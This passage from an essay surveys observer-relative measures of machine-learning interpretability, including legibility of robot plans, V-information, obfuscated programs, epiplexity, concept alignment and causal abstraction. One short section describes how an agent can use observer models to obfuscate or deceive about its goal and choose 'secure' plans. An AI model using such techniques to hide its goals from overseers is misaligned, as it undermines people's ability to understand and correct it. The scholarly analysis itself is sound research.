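Part of this problem is easy to fix by making u a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves the formula for conditional mutual information unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that signals could come from surveys, facial expressions or recordings of brain activity. A practical drawback is that the method needs a signal for every training case. *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) includes the user's effort and privacy among its criteria for personalised explanations, and notes that the information about the user could be as sensitive as their IQ.

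A longer list would still not capture every difference between users. Schneider and Handali note that an explanation can be adapted to a person in its complexity, the information it selects and the way it presents that information. Mutual information is well suited to selecting information. In one of their examples, a system explains a diagnosis by showing similar past patients, and might choose children rather than adults if the doctor is a pediatrician. But a table of numbers and a colour chart that encodes the same numbers have the same mutual information with the prediction, even if the user can follow only one of them. Neither Jung and Nardelli nor Zhang and colleagues have an answer to this. An answer would need a measure of information that depends on what the user can work out, as well as on the information she has.

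### Uncertainty about what an agent is doing

Ana, Ben and Carla are uncertain about a model's output. Someone watching a robot can see its outputs (its movements) but may be uncertain about its goals and abilities. Research on planning and robotics has separate terms for these kinds of uncertainty. *Explicability?* defines a plan as *explicable* to the extent that it is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. A plan is *predictable* if it leaves little doubt about which path the agent will take to a known goal, and *legible* if it leaves little doubt about which goal the agent has.

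A robot can have one of these qualities without another. If several routes to a door are equally short, each is explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take. If a robot takes a detour because its arm would hit the wall on the direct route, an observer who doesn't know about the arm will find the detour inexplicable, even if she can predict the rest of it once it has begun.

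Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, put the three ideas into one framework. The observer has several hypotheses M about the agent, each covering its goal, abilities and costs, and gives each a prior probability. One special hypothesis, M⁰, is that the agent is something she hasn't thought of. Under M⁰, every possible behaviour is equally likely. When she has seen the beginning τ of the agent's behaviour, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

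P(M | τ) ∝ P(τ | M) P(M).

Each measure is then proportional to a probability:

- explicability: 1 − P(M⁰ | τ), the probability that one of her explicit hypotheses is right;
- legibility: P(true goal | τ), not counting M⁰;
- predictability: P(the rest of the agent's actual behaviour | τ).

A common choice for P(τ | M) is a "noisy rational" model, in which the probability of a behaviour is proportional to e^(−βC), where C is its cost to the agent. An observer with a large β expects the agent to choose almost perfectly. A small β can represent an observer who can't distinguish plans with similar costs, so the framework makes at least some allowance for an observer's limited abilities.

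Suppose an office manager watches a robot that is fetching coffee. She gives a probability of 0.45 to coffee, 0.45 to mail and 0.10 to something she hasn't thought of. The table shows three ways the robot might begin, with invented probabilities for each under her three hypotheses.

| Opening moves | If coffee | If mail | If something else | Explicability | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, towards both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
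| An early turn towards the coffee | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| A long detour that rules out the mail | 0.001 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, coffee gets a weight of 0.45 × 0.001 = 0.00045 and "something else" gets 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The manager is therefore 92% sure that the robot is doing something she hasn't thought of. A colleague who is certain that the robot wants either coffee or mail would be 100% sure that it wants coffee, since it can no longer reach the mail. The detour has a legibility of 0.08 for her and 1 for him, although they watched the same moves. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, earlier definitions of legibility assumed an observer like the colleague, so a robot following them could take absurdly roundabout routes.

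Experiments with people on Mechanical Turk gave this framework some support. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, told participants that a robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else, and showed them a map that included a plant and a trash bin. Of 30 people who saw a detour that ruled out the mail, 27 answered that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. Of 31 who saw a more natural route, 28 correctly answered coffee. People seem to consider possibilities outside the list they were given. But the experiment varied the route and not the observers' beliefs, so it doesn't show that the detour would have been legible to people who had ruled out other goals.

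In another experiment, participants rated how surprising a robot's route was on two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more alternative routes to the goal. The average rating was 8.2 out of 10 on that map and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). This fits the framework, in which a route is less explicable if the agent passed up many better ones. The evidence is thin, however, because only 22 people remained after the researchers excluded 12 who failed a check on whether they expected a straight path.

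In one example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot's first moves leave only one possible path, which is the same whether its goal is coffee or mail. If the manager thinks the two goals are equally likely and rules out any others, she has zero entropy about where the robot will go and 1 bit about why, like the observer who couldn't tell which algorithm was computing x² − y². The measure in explainable empirical risk minimization depends only on outputs, so it would put her uncertainty at zero.

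All of this depends on knowing the observer's beliefs. *Explicability?* notes that people have fairly uniform expectations about routes, since nearly everyone expects a robot to take a short one, but that expectations about more complex tasks can differ greatly. A model of the observer based on crowd feedback may therefore not fit any particular person well. Beliefs also change. The paper suggests that people may get used to a robot's quirks, so that its behaviour becomes more explicable to them even though the robot stays the same.

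### Certain but wrong

Legibility and predictability require the observer to be right. A manager who is sure that the robot is fetching mail has no uncertainty about its goal, but if it is fetching coffee, its legibility is zero. Explicability requires only that one of her hypotheses account for what she sees. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot that behaves as people expect can reinforce their mistaken beliefs about it, and compare this to a white lie. Explicable behaviour can therefore mislead an observer in the same way as an unfaithful explanation.

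The same calculations can help an agent hide its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues measure obfuscation by H(M | τ), the observer's remaining entropy about the agent, and deception by how little probability she gives to the truth. An obfuscating agent tries to keep her entropy high, while a deceptive one can succeed even when her entropy is low, as long as she settles on the wrong hypothesis.

An agent that keeps several goals plausible may still reveal its real goal to an observer who has its planning algorithm. She can run the algorithm with each possible goal and see which one produces the behaviour she observed. *Explicability?* calls a plan secure if the algorithm would produce the same observations whichever of those goals was the real one, so rerunning it would not help her tell them apart.

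## Encrypted and obfuscated programs: information that only some observers can use

Suppose a company publishes every weight of a neural network that always gives the same output for the same input. The weights and the input together determine the output, so for anyone who has both,

H(output | weights, input) = 0.

Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer who can compute without limit. By that measure, an explanation can't remove any uncertainty for a user who already has a network's weights. Every open network therefore counts as perfectly interpretable to everyone who downloads it, and so does every one-line formula. This leaves the relational account with no differences between observers to explain, and the intrinsic account with no way to rank models. Taking account of what a user already knows, as Jung and Nardelli do, doesn't help, because a user who has the weights still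 has nothing left to learn by this measure.

### Limiting what the observer can compute

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this observer with a set V of predictors. Each predictor f takes some side information x, or nothing (∅), and gives a probability to each possible value y of the unknown Y. The set represents everything the observer is able to do with x. Her V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that predictors in V can reach or approach:

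H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], taken over all f in V,

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)], taken over all f in V.

V-information, or usable information, is the difference between the two:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which lets the observer disregard x and guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

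The rule "approve if exactly one of the two partners has a job" shows how the measures differ. Suppose all four combinations of job status are equally common, so the decision has 1 bit of entropy. The partners' job statuses then carry 1 bit of mutual information about the decision. An observer who can use a small decision tree gets the whole bit. An observer who can only turn a weighted sum into a probability gets 0 bits, because no choice of weights does better on average than predicting 50% every time. Adding a column that records whether the two job statuses differ gives the second observer the full bit, even though anyone could have worked out that column from the original two.

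Mutual information can't grow in this way. The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Xu and colleagues say that V-information violates this inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly verbal, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and V-information is a different quantity. Likewise, an explanation of an open network gives Shannon's observer no new information, but it can help a limited reader, as the extra column does.

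### A message and its key

Public-key encryption makes the gap between the two measures as wide as possible. In a toy version of RSA, an applicant publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send her the number 4, the bank raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. She finds her private number, 7, from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. She subtracts 1 from each and multiplies the results to get 20, then chooses 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor these in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

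Suppose the bank uses a real key to send its decision, with approval and refusal equally likely. It mixes random digits into the message so that an eavesdropper can't encrypt both possible decisions and compare the results with the message. The encrypted message and the public key still determine the decision, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it for everyone, but the usable information is 1 bit for the applicant and practically 0 for the eavesdropper.

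By Shannon's measure, the private key would give the eavesdropper no new information, because the public key already determines it, yet having it would reveal the whole bit. The loan applicant, by contrast, needed a key to the one-line program because no amount of computing could have told her that s stood for her salary. Mutual information represents that kind of ignorance well.

Decryption is fast with the private key, so if V contains every fast program, it contains one with this applicant's private key written into it. Because V-entropy depends on the best predictor in V, we would then credit the eavesdropper with the full bit. We can avoid this by letting the keys vary from case to case and including the public key in x. A successful predictor then needs a general method of breaking keys, and no fast one is known. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make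 the underlying criticism that V-entropy limits the time for using a predictor but not the time for finding it. The same problem arises with human readers, who may never think of the method that would let them predict well.

### A program and its scrambled copy

A defender of the intrinsic account could say that the message itself is as clear as ever, but the eavesdropper lacks access to it. This is harder to say about an obfuscated program, which its reader can inspect and run. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues informally define an obfuscator as something that turns a program into another that has the same functionality but is "unintelligible" in some sense.

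The bank could mildly obfuscate its rule, 2s − 5d − 10m > 0, by calculating a = s + d and b = s − d and approving a loan when

7b − 3a − 20m > 0.

For s = 50, d = 13 and m = 3, this gives 259 − 189 − 60 = 10, which is twice the old score of 5. The new score is always twice the old one, so the two programs agree on every application. But it is no longer obvious that debts count against the applicant. Practical obfuscators also add junk code and rearrange the program. Suppose that readers with a pencil and one minute always predict the original program's decisions correctly, but are right only 60% of the time about a heavily scrambled copy. If approvals and refusals are equally common, and so are the two kinds of error, these readers can use 1 bit from the original and 0.03 bits from the copy. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. As with the keys, we have to imagine readers facing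 many different programs, because someone who already knew the bank's rule could use it to predict the copy's decisions.

Language models also have trouble with obfuscated programs. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) tested how well they predict programs' outputs, using 1,922 cases from one set of programs and 1,378 from another. Obfuscation made the predictions worse on both sets, though it didn't change the programs' behaviour.

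Obfuscation can also mislead a reader. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) lists confident misinterpretation of misleading names among its effects on people. The V-information for a single case can then be negative. Suppose a reader would give the true output a probability of 50% without seeing the program, but gives it only 10% after reading it, because the variable for debts is named "savings". The V-information for her in that case is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits.

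The obfuscated copy is good evidence that form matters, because the reader stays the same and only the program's text changes. Some intrinsic measures miss this change. By Scorzato's measure, the two programs are equally complex because they yield the same results and so have the same shortest formulation. A measure that counts the operations in the text as written can distinguish them. But the change in form matters only to readers with limited time or ability, since an unlimited reader predicts both programs perfectly.

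Encryption can produce a reversal without any relevant difference in form. Suppose the bank encrypts its program once for Ana and once for Ben, in files of equal length. Ana can read only the first and Ben only the second, so they rank the files' interpretability in opposite orders. Both files look like noise to anyone else. The defender can again reply that encryption is a lock on the program, not a feature of it. This reply works for a file that nobody can run until they decrypt it. But with an obfuscated program, it is hard to say where removing the lock ends and understanding the program begins, because the reader does both by working on a text they already have.

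Obfuscation also has limits. An ideal obfuscator, called a virtual black box, would produce code that reveals nothing beyond what an observer could learn from inputs and outputs. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) explains that Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program, by constructing functions whose code reveals a secret however it is obfuscated. Roughly, such a program outputs its secret when its input is a program that behaves as it does. Anyone with the code, however scrambled, can therefore get the secret by running the program on itself, while someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs has no such program to supply.

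A weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that observers with limited computing power can't tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that compute the same function. If a programmer chose one of the two ways of computing x² − y² and obfuscated the program to this standard, such an observer couldn't tell which one the programmer had chosen, even with the complete obfuscated code.

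### Fixing V at human abilities

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information" and says that human learners meet the definition of a predictive family. If we fix V as everything an unaided human can predict, then V-information over a given range of cases depends only on the system. This would be a quantitative version of the mixed view. "Interpretable" would work like "weighs two kilograms," which people who never leave the Earth can treat as a property of the object alone.

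Experimenters fix such a V in practice when they choose participants and set rules for them, though nobody can write it down. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), 50 computer science undergraduates had 75 minutes to predict the outputs of 12 programs at various levels of obfuscation. They had paper and pencil but could not run code or use a search engine or a language model. Even this narrow group contained quite different observers, since 16 had no JavaScript experience and 11 had at least a year.

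A student who is allowed to use a language model is a different observer from one who isn't, and what she can predict may change with the next model. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) tests whether traditional obfuscation still works against such models, using seven models and five methods of protection. It finds that in some conditions the model's capability matters more than the programming language or the method of protection. A program that is unintelligible under this year's V could therefore become intelligible without any change to its text.

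Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they test whether a pattern of brain activity contains some piece of information. They usually train a simple, often linear, decoder to read it out. *Use and usability* (2026) gives two reasons for this. One is that complex decoders can need too much data. The other is that a simple decoder approximates what the next area of the brain can read, assuming that the brain can do linear but not nonlinear decoding. The second reason is much better because it derives V from whoever or whatever will use the information. People who study interpretability are also tempted by the first reason. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is easier to estimate reliably when V is simple, but that doesn't make a simple V a good description of an applicant.

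The owner of a system shouldn't choose V alone. A company might describe its readers as experts with computers when a regulator asks whether its model is transparent, and as ordinary people with pencils when it wants to show that its trade secrets are safe, and the numbers it reports could be correct in both cases.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

V-information measures how much uncertainty a limited observer can remove. Finzi and colleagues also measure how much she has to learn in order to remove it. Let P range over programs that can calculate probabilities for some data X within a time limit T, and let |P| be a program's length in bits. The best program, P*, minimises

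|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the cost of describing the program, and the second is the cost of describing the data with its help. For the best program, they call these the *epiplexity* and the time-bounded entropy of the data:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to her.

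A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of, say, 128 bits into a much longer sequence of perhaps a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the sequence is at most 128 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer who lacks the seed and is limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum entropy, here about a million bits, and almost no epiplexity, or structure she could learn. An observer with the seed and the generator's code can predict every bit.

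Their experiments with cellular automata bear more directly on interpretability, because the mechanisms are tiny. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries describes the whole mechanism. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps on 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which had little entropy or epiplexity. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. They kept improving on rule 54 as training continued, and its epiplexity was high.

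The three tables are the same size, so the number of entries can't explain why the results differ. Someone who thinks interpretability is intrinsic to a system can fairly reply that the differences still come from the rules. But those differences matter only to an observer who doesn't know the rule or can't apply it 48 × 64 = 3,072 times, which a laptop can do in an instant.

More computing power can even reduce the structure that an observer needs. At first, models with more computation extracted more structure from rule 54, probably by learning about patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain point, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this model could apply the short rule repeatedly instead of learning the patterns. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual, and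 expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data.

The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. Shannon's total is the same in either order. With enough computation, the position-first order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, but with little computation the difference disappeared. So putting the position first gives an observer more to learn only if the observer has enough computation.

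Epiplexity resembles Scorzato's complexity with a time limit added, and the limit makes it relative to an observer. But it does not measure interpretability. Scorzato would count a long description against a model, while Finzi and colleagues count it as structure worth learning. Low epiplexity is also ambiguous, because the data can be simple, like the output of rule 15, or look like noise, like the output of rule 30.

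The epiplexity of data can change completely when an observer has access to the mechanism that produced it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a program that simulates market crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices has a lot to discover, but the epiplexity of those prices can collapse once she also has the code. Epiplexity is difficult to measure, however. Finzi and colleagues use two methods, and the easier one takes the area under a model's learning curve above its final error. They admit that this method is not rigorous. It typically gives values several times as large as those from their slower method, though the two usually rank data sets similarly.

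### Interpretive efficiency

Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, takes the opposite approach and keeps the data processing inequality. A "channel" φ turns an input X into a representation Z = φ(X), such as a short list of features. Its efficiency, estimated from N samples, is

E(φ;N) = S(φ;N) / S_ref(N),

where S scores how useful the representation is for some task and S_ref is the score of a reference. In the experiments, S is an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the correct answer, and the reference is the raw input.

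Katende requires E to satisfy five axioms. E must lie between 0 and 1. A channel's E must be at least as high as that of any other channel that someone could simulate from its output. Further processing must never raise E, and a change of coordinates that preserves "interpretive content" must leave it the same. E must also approach a limit as the number of samples grows. Katende writes that, on this view, interpretability depends on the structure of "the representation itself". This is the intrinsic account, at least once someone has chosen the task.

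These axioms again assume an unlimited observer. Katende gives invertible linear changes as an example of a harmless change of coordinates. Replacing salary s and debts d with a = s + d and b = s − d is such a change, so the bank's scrambled inputs get the same score as the originals, whoever reads them.

Katende's experiment with handwritten digits underestimates how much information the reduced data keeps. It reduced 64-pixel images to 16 principal components, which are weighted sums of the pixels that keep as much of the variation as possible. Their efficiency was 0.342, but a classifier using them was right 95.1% of the time. Katende takes this as a sign of redundancy, but the true share of the information must be much higher than 34%. Ten equally common digits have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of entropy, and a classifier with that accuracy leaves at most 0.44 bits of uncertainty, by a standard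 result called Fano's inequality. The 16 components must therefore carry at least 87% of the information about the digit. The estimate is so low because it adds up the information in each feature separately, which counts shared information many times. For the raw pixels, it comes to 13.85 bits, more than four times the entropy of the digit's identity.

The same estimate also violates the axiom about coordinates. All 64 principal components together preserve all the information in the 64 pixels, and 64 random combinations of the pixels almost certainly do too, so both sets should have an efficiency of 1. The principal components scored 0.560 and the random combinations scored 1.404. Katende attributes scores above 1 to bias in the estimates. But an estimator that examines features one at a time is itself a limited observer, so its results depend on which coordinates represent the information.

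## Translating between a user's reasoning and a model's

The bank's scrambled program confuses the applicant because it calculates with a = s + d and b = s − d instead of her salary, s, and her debts, d. She could make sense of it by translating, reading "salary plus debts" wherever the program has a. Several recent definitions of interpretability use translations like this one. On these definitions, a model is interpretable to a user if its terms and reasoning correspond to hers.

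### Matching vocabularies

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, note that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential when a model explains a diagnosis to a doctor, but gibberish to her patient. They therefore give each observer a vocabulary H of her own concepts, which she understands by definition. These concepts need not be the causes of what she sees. Nearly everyone understands "red", for example, though few people know the biology that makes an apple look ripe.

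The model has its own internal quantities M, and the user needs to know which of her names to give them. Marconato and colleagues imagine her turning a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, while she watches the model's quantities. If she turns the "debts" knob and one quantity moves in a way she can follow, she can call that quantity "debts". In the simplest case, she can change each concept without affecting the others. The model's quantities are then aligned with her concepts if each one that she is supposed to understand has the form

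M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j).

Here H_π(j) is a single human concept, N_j is random noise, and μ_j on average either always rises or always falls as the concept increases. A quantity equal to three times the applicant's debts passes this test, and so does the logarithm of her debts. The variable a in the scrambled program fails because it changes when either salary or debts change. A quantity that rises with debts up to 20,000 and then falls also fails, since the same value could mean small debts or large ones.

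A broader version of the definition lets a model mix concepts within a block, for example by storing an object's position as an angle and a distance. If salary and debts form a block, a and b can satisfy this version, because together they determine s and d. But the user must also be able to work through the transformation, and Marconato and colleagues say that this depends on her knowledge and cognitive limits. The scrambled inputs are therefore aligned only for a user who can solve two simple equations in her head.

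Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment is sufficient for interpretability. A user may misread an explanation made of perfectly aligned concepts because she is distracted, confused or overloaded with information. Perfect alignment is not necessary either. People often communicate successfully without quite agreeing on what their words mean, and a model that judges whether apples are ripe can represent blue strangely without confusing users if its explanations never mention blue. Alignment is also separate from faithfulness, because an explanation can use the applicant's concepts exactly as she does and still misdescribe the network.

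A more serious problem is that a user and a model can share a vocabulary without sharing a way of reasoning. The user knows that heating metal changes its colour. A model may have one quantity that matches her "temperature" and another that matches her "colour", but no connection between them, so if she raises the temperature inside the model, the colour stays the same. Marconato and colleagues use this example to show that alignment alone doesn't guarantee that changes in the model have the effects she expects.

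### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as agreement between the model's reasoning and the user's, which they call inference equivariance. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reaching a conclusion, and τ a translation from the model's terms into hers. The model is interpretable to her through τ if

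τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

On the left, we run the model and translate its output. On the right, we translate the input and let the user reason.

Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans for couples. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. An applicant believes the bank lends to couples in which exactly one partner has a job. Her rule and the network's look unrelated until someone gives her the translation: x₁ = 1 means the first partner has a job, x₂ = 1 means the second partner has *no* job, and an output of 1 means approval.

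| x₁, x₂ | Translated input | Her conclusion | Network's output, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Only the second partner has a job | Approve | 1: approve |
| 0, 1 | Neither partner has a job | Refuse | 0: refuse |
| 1, 0 | Both partners have jobs | Refuse | 0: refuse |
| 1, 1 | Only the first partner has a job | Approve | 1: approve |

The two routes agree in all four cases, so the network is completely interpretable to her. If they agreed in only some cases, Barbiero and colleagues would call it partially interpretable.

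The same network can fail the test with another user. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) consider a student and a researcher trying to understand a probabilistic version of the "exactly one" rule. The student can reason only with weighted sums, while the researcher can also use functions with a bend in them. No weighted sum can represent the rule, so inference equivariance holds for the researcher and fails for the student. With a simple threshold, the student could get three of the four cases right. Because the two have the same question and the same information, this example illustrates the relational account more cleanly than examples in which people want to know different things. It is not evidence about real students, since the student's limits are part of the example.

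A user can also make correct predictions from a wrong translation. Suppose the applicant reverses the meaning of both inputs and reads x₁ = 1 as "the first partner has no job" and x₂ = 1 as "the second partner has a job". She then thinks the first row describes a couple in which only the first partner works, and still predicts approval. She predicts all four decisions correctly, even though she is wrong about both partners every time. The 2025 paper describes the same problem using two Latin number words with swapped meanings. The 2026 paper concludes that predicting a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)".

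### A billion cases

A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs would need a table with 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 rows, which would take the applicant 34 years to check at one row per second. Both papers say that 100 black-or-white pixels would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is an exaggeration, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, but nobody could check that table either, and checking a sample of rows guarantees nothing about the others.

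The 2026 paper therefore adds three conditions to inference equivariance. It calls all four "symmetries", because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation. The first addition, information invariance, replaces the inputs X with a much smaller set of variables Z that keeps everything relevant to the output:

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X).

If five yes-or-no concepts, such as "has a stable income", can replace the 30 inputs, the table shrinks to 32 rows. Each row covers every application with the same five values. But the smaller table covers only the step from concepts to decision. Someone still has to check that the model applies "stable income" to the same applications as the user would, and there are a billion possible applications.

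Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with all the objects that satisfy them. Under their condition of concept closure, a sound translation must keep those objects the same, so "black" can become "noir" but not "un". This would rule out the applicant's reversed reading if she could find out which partners have jobs. When the data fit both readings, she needs more information to choose between them. Concept closure also excludes a decision tree that tests single pixels, however few nodes it has, because people don't use single pixels as concepts.

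Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. If she can reason only about weighted sums, the model must be a weighted sum. This condition makes the dependence on the user explicit. Barbiero and colleagues use it to answer Murphy's 2023 claim that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. They argue, reasonably, that a definition can be universal and still refer to a user, as three of their four symmetries do.

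### The user as a design specification

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn such conditions into instructions for building models. They start from a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary with definite meanings and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three premises. Concept alignment requires each word to mean the same in the model as it does to the user, so if enlarging an apple raises her score for "size", it must also raise the model's. Formal interaction requires the concepts to determine the output, so turning the apple upside down must not change the prediction if it changes none of the shared concepts. Bounded reasoning excludes combinations of concepts that she couldn't handle, such as a rule with a thousand conditions.

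Engineers can add a penalty to training for each premise that the model violates. For a user who reasons in straight lines, the third premise requires that

f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every concept value c and every shift δ. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the right-hand side comes to c² + δ².

The penalty for the second premise depends on how much of the output's sensitivity to small changes lies outside the user's concepts. The score in the bank's one-line program changes by 2, −5 and −10 for each unit of salary, debts and missed payments. If the user has concepts for salary and debts but none for missed payments, the penalty is

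1 − (2² + 5²)/(2² + 5² + 10²) = 0.78.

The penalty falls to zero if she has all three concepts. Only a penalty of zero means the same thing in any units. If the bank counted missed payments in tens, the 0.78 would rise to almost 1, though every decision would be the same. Using the penalty to measure a model's interpretability therefore requires some care.

Engineers can also build the premises into the model's architecture, for instance by calculating the output from the concepts alone. Either way, the relation to a user becomes a design specification. Once somebody has written down the vocabulary, collected examples of how the user applies it and chosen the permitted functions, an engineer can test a model without a user present. Barbiero and colleagues say that different premises about the user lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates lead to different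 geometries.

This applies the mixed view, and it has the same weakness as any standard observer. The specification is not evidence that real applicants resemble the user it describes, so a bank could meet it exactly and still have a model that few of its customers understand. Marconato and colleagues point out that concept labels often come from general collections, where a familiar word may not mean what a particular expert means by it. Hiring crowd workers to supply the labels is impractical in fields that need expertise, such as medical diagnosis.

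Forcing a model to predict from concepts alone can also lose information. In the couples example, suppose the only concept is whether the first partner has a job. If all four combinations are equally common, this concept carries no information about the correct decision, so any model restricted to it would be right only half the time. Barbiero and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the weights on the concepts could vary with the rest of the input. Varying the weights improves accuracy but makes the model's behaviour on new inputs hard to predict, unless the weights must come from a fixed list that someone can check.

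A model's concept scores can also carry information that users don't notice. Marconato and colleagues describe a model trained to represent the shape and size of a figure in an image, whose scores for those two concepts also reveal the figure's position. This is called concept leakage, and a user who reads the score as "size" is therefore partly mistaken about what it measures.

*Standard Interpretable Model* argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. It reports that language models built on its theory match the performance of equivalent opaque ones. That can't be true for every vocabulary of concepts, because a model that uses only those concepts can't use information they lack. A model can stay accurate if its designers choose richer concepts or let some information reach the output by another route. But in the second case,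 fixing the concepts no longer fixes the output, and the second premise fails for that part of the model.

### When the translation does all the work

The most serious problem with these definitions is that they may be too easy to satisfy. Barbiero and colleagues accept that "in principle, any function is interpretable", given a suitable translation and a suitable h, but both can be trivial. Suppose the translation turns each input into the model's decision about it and leaves outputs unchanged, and the user repeats what she is told. Then τ(x) = m(x) for inputs, h changes nothing, and the two routes agree for every model. Describing each picture by Scorzato's coordinate ξ₀ works the same way, because ξ₀ already contains the network's answer.

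*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem. The paper studies causal abstraction, in which researchers intervene on a network's internal state to test whether it carries out a particular algorithm. One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or within neither. An algorithm could check the left pair, check the right pair and compare the results.

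To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on an input in which both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". She then takes the part of the internal state that supposedly records the result for the left pair and replaces it with the corresponding part from an input whose left pair doesn't match. The algorithm's answer would now be "no", so the network's answer should also be "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

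Networks often spread a result over many neurons, so the researcher applies a reversible map φ to the internal state, swaps part of the mapped state, and then applies φ in reverse. The map serves as the translation. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The other two assumptions show roughly why the result holds. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, so φ can in effect look up the input and compute what the algorithm would do. For each possible output, every layer must also have a state that leads to it, so the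 reverse map can select the state that gives the algorithm's answer. Finding that one of two equivalent algorithms, like the two for x² − y², matches under some map therefore gives an observer no evidence about which one the network uses.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments the maps also succeeded with networks that couldn't. For the task with pairs, a sufficiently complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Of the language models Sutter and colleagues tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so the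 ability that appeared to be in them must have come from the maps.

A map that exists in theory can still be hard to learn. One algorithm for the task with pairs copied the first object and calculated the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small. As the largest language model trained, simpler maps could match it almost perfectly. An observer may therefore learn something about the network from how complex a map has to be, even when she can learn nothing from the fact that one exists.

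### Which limits are principled?

Allowing only linear maps would block the general proof. Linear maps also followed the largest model's progress on the sentence task more closely than non-linear maps did. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps had learned some of the task. The restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the concepts they are looking for are linear, but admit that they have no principled way to choose in general.

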